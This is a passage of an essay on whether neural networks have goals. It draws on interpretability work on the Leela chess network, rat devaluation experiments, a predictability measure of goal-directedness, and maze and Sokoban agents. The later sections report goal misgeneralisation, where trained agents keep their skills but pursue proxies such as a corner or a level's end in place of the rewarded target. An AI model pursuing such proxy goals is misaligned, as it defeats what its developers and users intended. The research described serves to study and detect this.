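h₃ = f(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = f(x₄ − x₃)

The inputs are 0 or 1, and f replaces negative values by zero. If a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, then a is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, and b does the same for the second pair. Later layers compute

y = f(f(a − b) + f(b − a) − 0.99a − 0.99b)

and y = 0 means "yes". For the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, we get a = 0 and b = 1, so y is 0.01 and the answer is "no".

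Now we intervene by setting h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0, the values they would have had if the first pair had been 1, 0, while leaving the inputs unchanged. Then a = 1, y = f(−1.98) = 0, and the answer changes to "yes". We make the corresponding change in the algorithm by setting B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0, so the algorithm's answer also changes to "yes". Because the network and the algorithm agree under every such swap, we can say that h₁ and h₂ together realise B₁.

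The network's answers alone would not have settled this. An algorithm that compared x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ would give the same answers as the network on all sixteen inputs, since both output "yes" exactly when the number of ones is even. But no neurons in this network hold the result of comparing x₁ with x₃, so there is no such result to swap.

In trained networks, variables seldom correspond so neatly to groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, no group of neurons matched B₁. They found B₁ only after rotating the space of activations, which means reading mixtures such as 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ instead of single neurons. The simple algorithm then fitted the network.

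The realist can therefore ask whether a network has a variable that stands for an outcome. Replacing the kitchen's stored position with the bathroom's in the delivery robot was an intervention on such a variable. If a network has one, an explanation that mentions the goal describes part of how the network works, and the superfluity version is wrong about that network.

### Looking ahead in Leela

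Jenner and colleagues asked whether Leela's network considers future moves or relies on rules of thumb about the current position. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela failed. That left about 22,500 puzzles that were probably too hard to solve with rules of thumb.

For each puzzle, they made a second board that differed in one small detail, chosen to strongly affect Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the original board and, in one layer, replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered board. In the tenth layer, the square where the player's next piece would land, two moves ahead (h4 in the knight puzzle), was unusually important. Overwriting it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough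 to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the knight's destination and the altered square, whose importance is unsurprising, the most sensitive square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the present decision. One attention head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of the future move to the square of the immediate one. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's 4,095 other weights to zero all at once had a far smaller effect. The researchers then trained a simple formula to identify the future move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

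Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not work out exactly how it does so. Their puzzles also contain unusually many sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before the puzzles were selected, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Even if the numbers on h4 only represent the fact that a rook there would attack the king, as a critic might suggest, that is still information about a move that nobody has made, and the network uses it to choose the move before it.

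*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer puzzles. Squares involved in the fifth move of a sequence also affected the network's choice of first move. There were weaker signs of this for the seventh move, which seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made the network choose the other. However, the results varied a lot with the type of puzzle, and the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered for only some patterns of moves.

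Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but chose another in its final output. Some of these correct moves forced checkmate. They ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles and found the look-ahead working much as usual. But the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles in which it had dropped the correct move.

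Anyone who assumes Leela is trying to win will mispredict its moves in these puzzles. Every move can be calculated from the weights, including these failures, but the calculation doesn't show what the failures have in common. Describing the network as containing a look-ahead process and a preference for safety that sometimes overrides it allowed Sandmann and colleagues to explain the failures and undo most of them. This is still a higher-level description than the weights, but it is more detailed than "it is trying to win". It also fits Shea's worry about coherence, because the two tendencies can favour different moves.

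The experiments reveal states that represent future moves and guide present ones, which is much of what Shea requires for goal-directedness. They do not quite reveal a goal, because they show no state that represents winning. Researchers could replace such a state with one for losing, much as others have redirected maze-solving networks. Winning may be present only in how the weights rank one line of play above another, as with getting the queen out early in Dennett's example. An interpretationist will say that Leela wants to win, at least in positions where assuming so predicts its moves. A realist can say that Leela represents a mate on h4 and chooses a move that leads to it, while leaving open whether it wants anything more general.

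### Reading any computation into anything

All this assumes that there is a fact about which computation a system performs. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that there isn't, or at least that the fact is worthless. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B, while a rock passes through the physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B and so runs the program. Putnam argued that a similar trick works for any program of this kind. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecules in it was bound to have the right structure. If they are right, we could also attribute the chess program's plan to mate on h4 to an ordinary object such as a brick.

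David Chalmers replied that a program specifies not just one sequence of events but also what would happen if the system were in a different state or received a different input, which Putnam's definitions leave out. To implement Leela's network, a rock would have to change differently if the knight stood on another square. Chalmers also required separate variables in the program to correspond to separate parts of the system, and those parts to affect one another in ways that match the program's rules. Causal abstraction includes both requirements, since the match has to hold under interventions on particular parts.

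This seemed to solve the problem of the rock, but the problem has come back for neural networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation between network and algorithm can be as complicated as we like, any network implements any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions, which are fairly mild, are that every layer keeps enough information to recover the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it. A sufficiently complicated translation can then recover the input from the network's state, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and, after an intervention, translate back into a state that gives the required answer.

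They also tried this in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a complicated translation, the supposed algorithm matched language models with random weights in 100% of interventions, although those models cannot do the task. They measured this on examples they had not used to fit the translation, so the usual check against memorising did not expose the problem. When they allowed only linear translations, such as rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

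A sceptic can fairly conclude that a successful intervention alone does not establish what a network represents. We also need a limit on how much the translation may do, and no one has justified a particular limit from first principles. Linear translations have worked well so far, but *Parasite Features* (2026) warns that even they can mislead. In its example, a linear translation makes a language model appear to use the gender of a sentence's subject to decide whether the verb is plural. The translation does this by combining unrelated directions in the network's activations, including a neuron that plays no part in the model's computation.

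The Leela experiments are less vulnerable to this problem than most. Jenner and colleagues did not fit a translation to find the numbers they overwrote for h4, because the network's design assigns those numbers to that square. They had also guessed beforehand that the network would store information about a move at the squares where the piece starts or lands. Setting one attention weight to zero required no translation either. Only the formula for reading off the future move had to be trained, and it mostly failed when they tried it on a network with random weights.

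## Behavioural tests for a goal: a rat at a lever and a mouse in a grid

Researchers could look inside Leela and overwrite its numbers, but psychologists had to judge whether a rat has goals from its behaviour. For decades, many of them held a view of rats that resembles the "just weighted sums" objection. Behaviourists argued that when a hungry rat presses a lever and receives food, the food merely strengthens a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. The rat seems to be trying to get food, but it has only acquired a reflex that requires no idea of food. Edward Thorndike stated this principle in 1911, while Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that rats do expect the results of their actions. Both sides predicted that the rat would press the lever, and Nelson (2006) recounts in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that theorists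 made little progress until they had experiments that could separate the two views.

### Spoiling the food

The solution was to change the food and leave the lever unchanged. A rat that presses because it wants the food should press less once it dislikes the food. If instead the sight of the lever triggers the pressing, the rat should press as much as before, since the lever looks the same.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught one group to dislike the lever's food, by pairing it with a nausea-inducing injection, and taught a control group to dislike the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the groups differed only in whether the lever had delivered the food they disliked. When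 returned to the lever, the rats that disliked its food pressed less than the controls.

The lever had to deliver nothing during this test, because disliked pellets could have punished the pressing and weakened a mere reflex. Without any pellets, the rats had to combine two facts they had learned on separate occasions, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. According to de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, an animal passing the test must know that the action leads to the outcome, evaluate the outcome by its current needs, and use that evaluation to decide what to do.

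An animal that does both comes close to being goal-directed in Shea's sense, because something inside it has to represent the food while the food is absent. The review *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* similarly describes such actions as apparently performed with a representation of the goal in memory. Although the devaluation test measures only behaviour, it therefore gives evidence about internal states, unlike the cart's reliable arrival at the lamp.

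### How pressing turns into a habit

In 1982 Adams showed that a rat's lever pressing does not always depend on the value of the food. He rewarded every press with a pellet, and stopped training some rats after 100 pellets and others after 500. He then taught half the rats to dislike the pellets, and tested all of them with a lever that delivered none. The aversion reduced pressing in the rats trained with 100 pellets, but made little difference in those trained with 500. When the lever delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less however long their training had been, so the heavily trained rats had kept pressing the empty lever even though they disliked the pellets.

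Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second a habit. Anything a rat's neurons do besides adding presumably happened in both groups, so it can't explain why only one group passed. The result also means we should attribute a goal to a particular action at a particular time rather than to the animal as a whole, because a rat can keep performing an action after losing the goal behind it.

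Adams tried to find out what causes the change. Rats that pressed about as many times as the heavily trained ones, but earned only 100 pellets, still passed the test if they did so over two days and failed it if they took ten. Rats that earned 100 pellets by pressing and received several hundred more for free, with the lever out of reach, also failed. Repeating the movement therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Nelson reports that the rule for giving food also matters. Rats remained sensitive to the food's value when the supply depended on how often they pressed, but not when it depended mainly on how much time had passed.

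*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes how neuroscientists often model the difference, using two kinds of calculation from reinforcement learning. For a habit, the learner stores a single number, Q, for the value of pressing and adjusts it after each press:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward it received and α sets how fast it learns. After hundreds of pellets worth 1 each, Q is close to 1. A bad meal away from the lever leaves Q unchanged, because Q changes only after a press. For a goal-directed action, the learner stores the likely outcomes and their values separately and combines them when it has to choose:

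value of pressing = Σ P(outcome | press) × V(outcome)

If pressing the lever yields a pellet 90% of the time and a pellet is worth 1, the value of pressing is 0.9. If illness then lowers the value of a pellet to −1, the value of pressing falls to −0.9 before the rat touches the lever again. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* uses the same change from 1 to −1 to test a simulated learner in Adams's procedure.

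The formula for the goal-directed action is a sum weighted by probabilities. Some researchers doubt the model's account of habits, which they think come from repetition rather than from a stored value like Q. But the formula still shows that arithmetic can produce the behaviour that persuaded psychologists that rats have goals.

Overtraining does not always have the effect Adams found. Rats that learned two actions for two different rewards stayed sensitive to the rewards' value despite long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just drunk some. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that their rats were sensitive in the middle of training but not early or late.

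A rat can also fail the test for a reason other than habit. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and made them ill after they drank it. The next day, the rats performed the second action less often than controls but the first action as often as before. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again before the test also cut back on the first action. Until they tasted it again, the rats seem not to have learned that they no longer liked it, at least not in a way that could affect an action so far from the reward.

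### Reversing what the lever does

A second test leaves the food as it was and changes the effect of the action. Psychologists measure that effect as

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Acting makes the outcome more likely when ΔP is positive and less likely when it is negative. An animal that acts in order to get the outcome should stop when ΔP becomes negative, while one acting from habit should continue. In 1998 Anthony Dickinson and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then supplied sugar solution at random intervals, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press that lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it.

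Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tried a similar test on students, who pressed keys to earn coins when shapes appeared on a screen. During training, pressing brought coins with a probability of 0.6 and waiting brought none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with a probability of 0.6, but waiting brought them with a probability of 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. In the first experiment, the students practised one key for 24 two-minute blocks and another for only 6. When the rule changed, their pressing rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses a second on the first key and from 0.88 to 0.36 on the second. Four times as much practice made no difference, and two further experiments also found no effect.

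Devaluation tests on people have given similar results. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while people who had done so for one day did not. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits by overtraining, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time. In one attempt, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their left or right wrist. Some practised with each warning signal twice and others 33 times. After the researchers disconnected one wrist from the machine, the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected it.

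Later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also failed, but in two of them most participants kept working for the snack after only one day of training. The researchers concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They repeated the experiment with 107 students and made the devalued outcome a loss of money. Most of the students behaved in a goal-directed way, whether they had one day of training or three. Behaviour that looked like habit was more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions.

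These failures cast doubt on overtraining as a way to create habits in people, but not on the devaluation test as a way to detect goal-directed action. They also show that the test's two results are not equally informative. If a subject performs an action less often after its outcome loses value, and the controls are good, it is hard to see how habit alone could explain the drop. If the action continues, it may be a habit, or the subject may not know that the outcome has changed, or may still want it.

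### The test on a network with frozen weights

Running the devaluation test on a neural network takes some care, because developers usually stop adjusting the weights before anyone uses the network. Imagine a simulated robot whose network receives a camera picture and the charge of its battery, and keeps a memory in its activity from one moment to the next. During training, it has learned to press a red button for one kind of battery cell and a blue button for another. The test could then go as follows:

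1. Freeze the weights and make two identical copies of the network.
2. Away from the buttons, give the first copy cells of the "red" kind that now drain its charge, and give the second copy faulty cells of the "blue" kind.
3. Return both copies to the buttons, which now deliver nothing, and count the presses over many runs.
4. Offer each copy the cells directly, to check that it refuses the faulty ones.

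The network passes if the first copy presses the red button less than the second. This control is better than any available for rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that an exact copy differs from the original only in its history, so any difference in their behaviour must come from that history. They add that the comparison needs repeated runs because a network that picks its actions partly at random may not do the same thing twice.

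A network with frozen weights can still learn by storing what has just happened in its activity or, if it is a language model, in the text it is reading. The buttons must therefore deliver nothing during the test, as in the experiments on rats. For the same reason, clearing the network's memory before the test would undo the devaluation. A network with no memory and no information about its battery could not find out that the cells had become faulty, so it would fail the test, as would a person who had not been told that the milk was sour.

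A network might also pass the test without having the goal. If the training included many episodes in which a kind of cell turned bad, the network might have learned the rule "after trouble with red cells, avoid the red button", which is still a reflex, triggered by a longer sequence of events. To check, we could show the network, shortly before the test, that the buttons have swapped their cells. A network that has learned only the rule will still avoid the red button, while one that avoids the faulty cells will now avoid the blue button. For language models, Schulz and Scheuber warn that the training text already describes how people respond to many experiences, so a model may produce the expected response by continuing a familiar story.

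No published study seems to run the full devaluation test on a network with frozen weights. The closest precedent is from 2018, when Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with a memory on many short decision problems and then froze its weights. In one problem, each of two first choices usually led to its own second stage but occasionally led to the other's, and only the second stage gave a reward. Suppose that choosing A leads to B's usual second stage and is rewarded. A learner that repeats rewarded choices will choose A again, whereas one that uses what it knows about where each choice usually leads will switch to B. Wang's network tended to switch, although only its activity could change. The result is suggestive rather than decisive, because other researchers had already shown that some elaborate habits can look like planning on this kind of task.

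Many trained networks would probably do badly on the devaluation test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) compares people with networks on 15 Atari video games after a change that simplifies each game. People adapted easily, while the networks' performance usually dropped. This suggests that the networks had learned responses to familiar screens more than ways of winning, although it is not a devaluation test, since the value of winning stays the same. On this evidence, one could reasonably say that such networks have habits rather than goals.

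### Scoring a mouse by how predictable it is

Dennett holds that a system has a goal if supposing so helps to predict its behaviour, which leads to a different kind of test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In the paper's main example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and takes one step. MEG measures how much better we can predict that step by supposing that the mouse is after the cheese than by guessing at random.

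To calculate it, we need to know what a mouse that is after the cheese would do. It need not succeed every time, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible rate of success. For each rate, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, in order to assume nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does. In the one-step case, this behaviour has the form

q(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′))

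where U(d) is the value, or utility, of the result of step d, and the sum covers both possible steps. Let getting the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The number β then sets how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. With β = 0 it moves at random, and with β = ln 3 (about 1.1) it goes to the cheese 90% of the time. MEG is the score of whichever of these predictions fits best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln q(d) − ln(1/n)]

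Here n is the number of options, and the average is over what the mouse actually does. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

If a mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time, the best prediction gives that step a probability of 0.9. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's actual steps is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. Random guessing averages ln 0.5 = −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.37 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, which scores 0.19.

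A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since behaviour that reliable is unlikely to be an accident, but they note that a minus sign could distinguish the two cases. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same predictions. The score is 0 if the system cannot affect the outcome.

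They also tried the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. Agents that made more random moves had lower scores. The score of the best possible agent also fell when the researchers enlarged the target from one square to as many as 4 by 4, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing it.

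MEG and the devaluation test give very different results for simple systems. If we treat each turn of Braitenberg's crossed cart as a choice between left and right, and the lamp as the cheese, the cart scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. So does the marble in syrup, if we treat the direction it rolls as a choice. MEG therefore doesn't solve the problem of overbreadth. The cart would fail a devaluation test, because it would drive to the lamp even if the heat had melted its wheels the last time.

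MEG also cannot separate Adams's two groups of rats before he spoiled their food. A lightly trained rat and a heavily trained one that pressed the lever equally often would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that their measure depends on the situations in which they observe the system. They suggest that changing the situation, as the devaluation test does, could help to distinguish true goals from ones that merely happened to fit the observed behaviour.

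### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

The philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise MEG and similar measures in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They begin with cases where the measure seems to fail. Suppose there is no cheese in the grid. No path is then better than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible, and we can't distinguish it from one seeking cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, by this measure, any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't influence.

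MacDermott and colleagues can answer that every mouse in this grid scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but tying for the highest score does not make any of the behaviours goal-directed, because a score of 0 means only that supposing the goal does not improve our predictions.

However, MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that there is none. A mouse that would run straight to any cheese it saw also scores 0 when the grid contains no cheese. People who search methodically for the Holy Grail score 0 for the goal of finding it, because nothing they do can bring that about. We can test the mouse by putting cheese in the grid. For the Grail searchers, we would have to measure something else, such as how many unexplored castles they visit.

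Rajcic and Søgaard's next example is a stone that craves cheese. Since it cannot move, its actual behaviour is also the best it can do. But with only one option, its highest possible score is ln 1 = 0. They accept that the measure may already handle the stone, and turn to a mouse near a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. They think the answer in this case depends on how we model the situation.

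The definition gives a clear answer if falling into the hole is the only outcome we consider. Both steps then have the same utility, so the prediction is 50% each whatever β is, and even a mouse that always steps left scores 0. If we also record the side from which the mouse falls in, and suppose that it prefers the left, the same mouse scores 0.69. The two scores differ because they concern different goals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think this first group of problems would be easy to solve. They mention one approach, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which first measures what a system can do and then how far it uses that ability for a given task.

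### Which cheese, and which mouse?

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything that relieves hunger, or cheese now but not cheese tomorrow. If all the tests involve one hungry mouse and one piece of cheese, these goals all predict the same behaviour and get the same score. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and it may make no difference to anything the mouse has done so far.

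MacDermott and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem. When they enlarged the target, the best agent went to the nearest target squares and scored higher for the goal of reaching those few squares than for the goal that defined success, which was to reach any target square. They also admit that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables. At one extreme, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. They therefore think that measuring how far a language model pursues the goal of producing its own text would tell us little.

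Further experiments can rule out some of the candidates. We can offer the mouse cheese on one side and bread on the other, or feed it until it is full and see whether it still runs to the cheese, which is the devaluation test again. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives trained agents similar choices, between objects unlike the ones they had learned to reach, and ranks the objects with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent and depended more on some features of the training goal than on others. An agent trained to reach a red ball might, for instance, prefer a red box to a blue ball. The order of training also mattered, because a feature that the agent already valued kept it from coming to value a new one.

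MacDermott and colleagues cannot fully answer this objection, because no finite set of choices can exclude every alternative. The same is true of people. Someone who orders a coffee may want that coffee, any hot drink or an excuse to sit down, and may never have considered which, but we don't usually conclude that they want nothing. A goal can therefore be partly indefinite, which is a problem for anyone who needs an exact description of it but little reason to deny that it exists.

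The last problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise for the measure arises when several agents interact. They imagine two mice that smell the same cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Whether a move is good for one mouse depends on how the other decides, which depends in turn on the first mouse. Game-theoretic methods can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

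If the second mouse follows a fixed rule, even a complicated one, we can treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings and calculate the score as before. Networks with frozen weights and no memory of earlier rounds meet this condition exactly. This approach fails when the second mouse learns from each encounter, because its rule then changes with the behaviour we are trying to score. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the calculation may be infeasible in large problems even with a single agent.

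Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This seems too strong. We choose cheese as the possible goal, but once we have, anyone who watches the 90% mouse will get a score of 0.37. They are right that such a score does not establish that the mouse has exactly that goal and no other. But their argument does not help someone who denies goals only to machines, because it also applies to real mice.

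Neither test requires any assumption about what the system is made of. The devaluation test requires an action, an outcome and a way to make the outcome worse, while MEG requires a set of options and a way to find out what they lead to. We could run both tests on de Wynter's goats, given enough time. A sceptic who says that the tests reveal goals only in creatures of the right kind has moved to the exclusion version of the objection. The behaviourists' claim that a rat has only reflexes could be tested, because it implied that the rat would keep pressing for spoiled food. Adams and Dickinson found that it pressed less. The claim that a network only computes weighted sums implies nothing about which button the robot will press, so the robot's choice can't refute it.

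## Finding and changing a goal inside trained maze and puzzle networks

The devaluation test gives only indirect evidence of a state inside a rat that represents its food. In a neural network, researchers can look for a state that represents a target and overwrite it to see whether the behaviour changes. They have done this in networks that play two simple games, finding cheese in a maze and pushing boxes onto marked squares.

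### A mouse that runs to the corner

To look for a goal inside a network, researchers first need some idea of what the goal is, and the training objective is an unreliable guide. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse could still find its way through mazes it had never seen, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions a network keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its makers rewarded. The cleaning robot that steers to the window instead of the charger was an imaginary example of this.

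Another of their networks learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of trials. A third network earned rewards for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

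A network can also fail in new conditions through incompetence. To distinguish the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path, either that something is heading for a particular square or that a device without any target produces the path. In a small test grid, a path that led straight to the wrong square was about eight million times more probable under the first explanation. A path that got stuck when the starting point changed was more probable under the second. The test uses only behaviour, and they explicitly use "goal" in a behavioural sense.

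Behaviour can suggest the wrong goal, as the best-known example from Langosco and colleagues shows. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps from left to right, and during training the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the character usually ran past it to the end. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a network trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins probably lay in its path. To test whether the network's goal was to reach the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the character ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. Yet the network's critic, a part that estimates future reward and helps with training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned something different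 from the part that chose the moves, even though both were trained on the same rewards.

More varied training reduces the problem. When even 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the network missed far fewer of them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the network pursue them anywhere.

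### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of these maze networks, which has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the researchers could predict the network's choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even when the number of steps was the same.

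About halfway through the network, its state consists of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16 called channels. Each grid is laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

They then tested whether the network uses these channels by running it on one maze while replacing the 11 channels with those from another. The network's preferred move at the point where the routes parted changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the network mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information. A further check on 30 mazes was less clear. Replacing the 11 channels changed the probabilities of moves by an average of 1.26% when the cheese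 was in a different place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively.

The most striking experiment changed a single number. The researchers set one value in channel 55 to 5.5, at a position where there was no cheese, and the mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. This is very like replacing the kitchen's stored position in the delivery robot. To measure how well it worked, they took the probability of each correct step on the way to the chosen square and calculated

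score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps. Two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36, or 0.6. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with no cheese, the average score over all possible destinations was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures sound better than they are. If every step has a probability of 0.695, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is less than 3%, though the mouse may still arrive after a detour.

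The editing worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues did not find. They conclude that the network has several goals, selects among them according to the situation, and represents the cheese redundantly. A safer conclusion is that they found part of what steers the mouse towards the cheese. They did not find a comparable set of channels for the corner.

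### Reading a plan in Sokoban

The cheese is visible in the network's input image, so channels that track it might just be part of its visual processing. The puzzle game Sokoban is a harder test because playing it well depends on events that haven't happened yet. The player pushes four boxes onto four target squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban very well. It has three layers with memory, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move, with each run called a tick. It learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game. It solves more puzzles if it has to wait before its first move, which led researchers to suspect that it plans.

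Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. To look for plans, they used probes, which are simple formulas that predict something from a network's internal state. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, a probe predicts whether the player will push a box off it later in the game and in which direction, by computing

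score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of weights for each of the five answers: up, down, left, right and never. The answer with the highest score is the prediction. (The probe is itself a set of weighted sums.)

These probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. When their predictions are drawn as arrows on the squares, the arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues kept the player still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows increasingly matched what the network went on to do. In some puzzles, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked and then changed to a longer one that worked.

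Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that such a probe could predict pushes 50 moves ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar moments in other games. When the researchers made the network wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The network seems to have learned to walk in circles to get more time to plan.

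### Why reading is weaker evidence than changing

A successful probe shows that a network's state contains some information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network sets two neurons, h₁ and h₂, to 1 when the cheese is on the right and to −1 when it is on the left. Its output is 3h₂, and the mouse turns right if the output is positive. A probe on either neuron can tell where the cheese is with perfect accuracy. But when the cheese is on the right, the mouse still turns right if we set h₁ to −1, and it turns left only if we set h₂ to −1.

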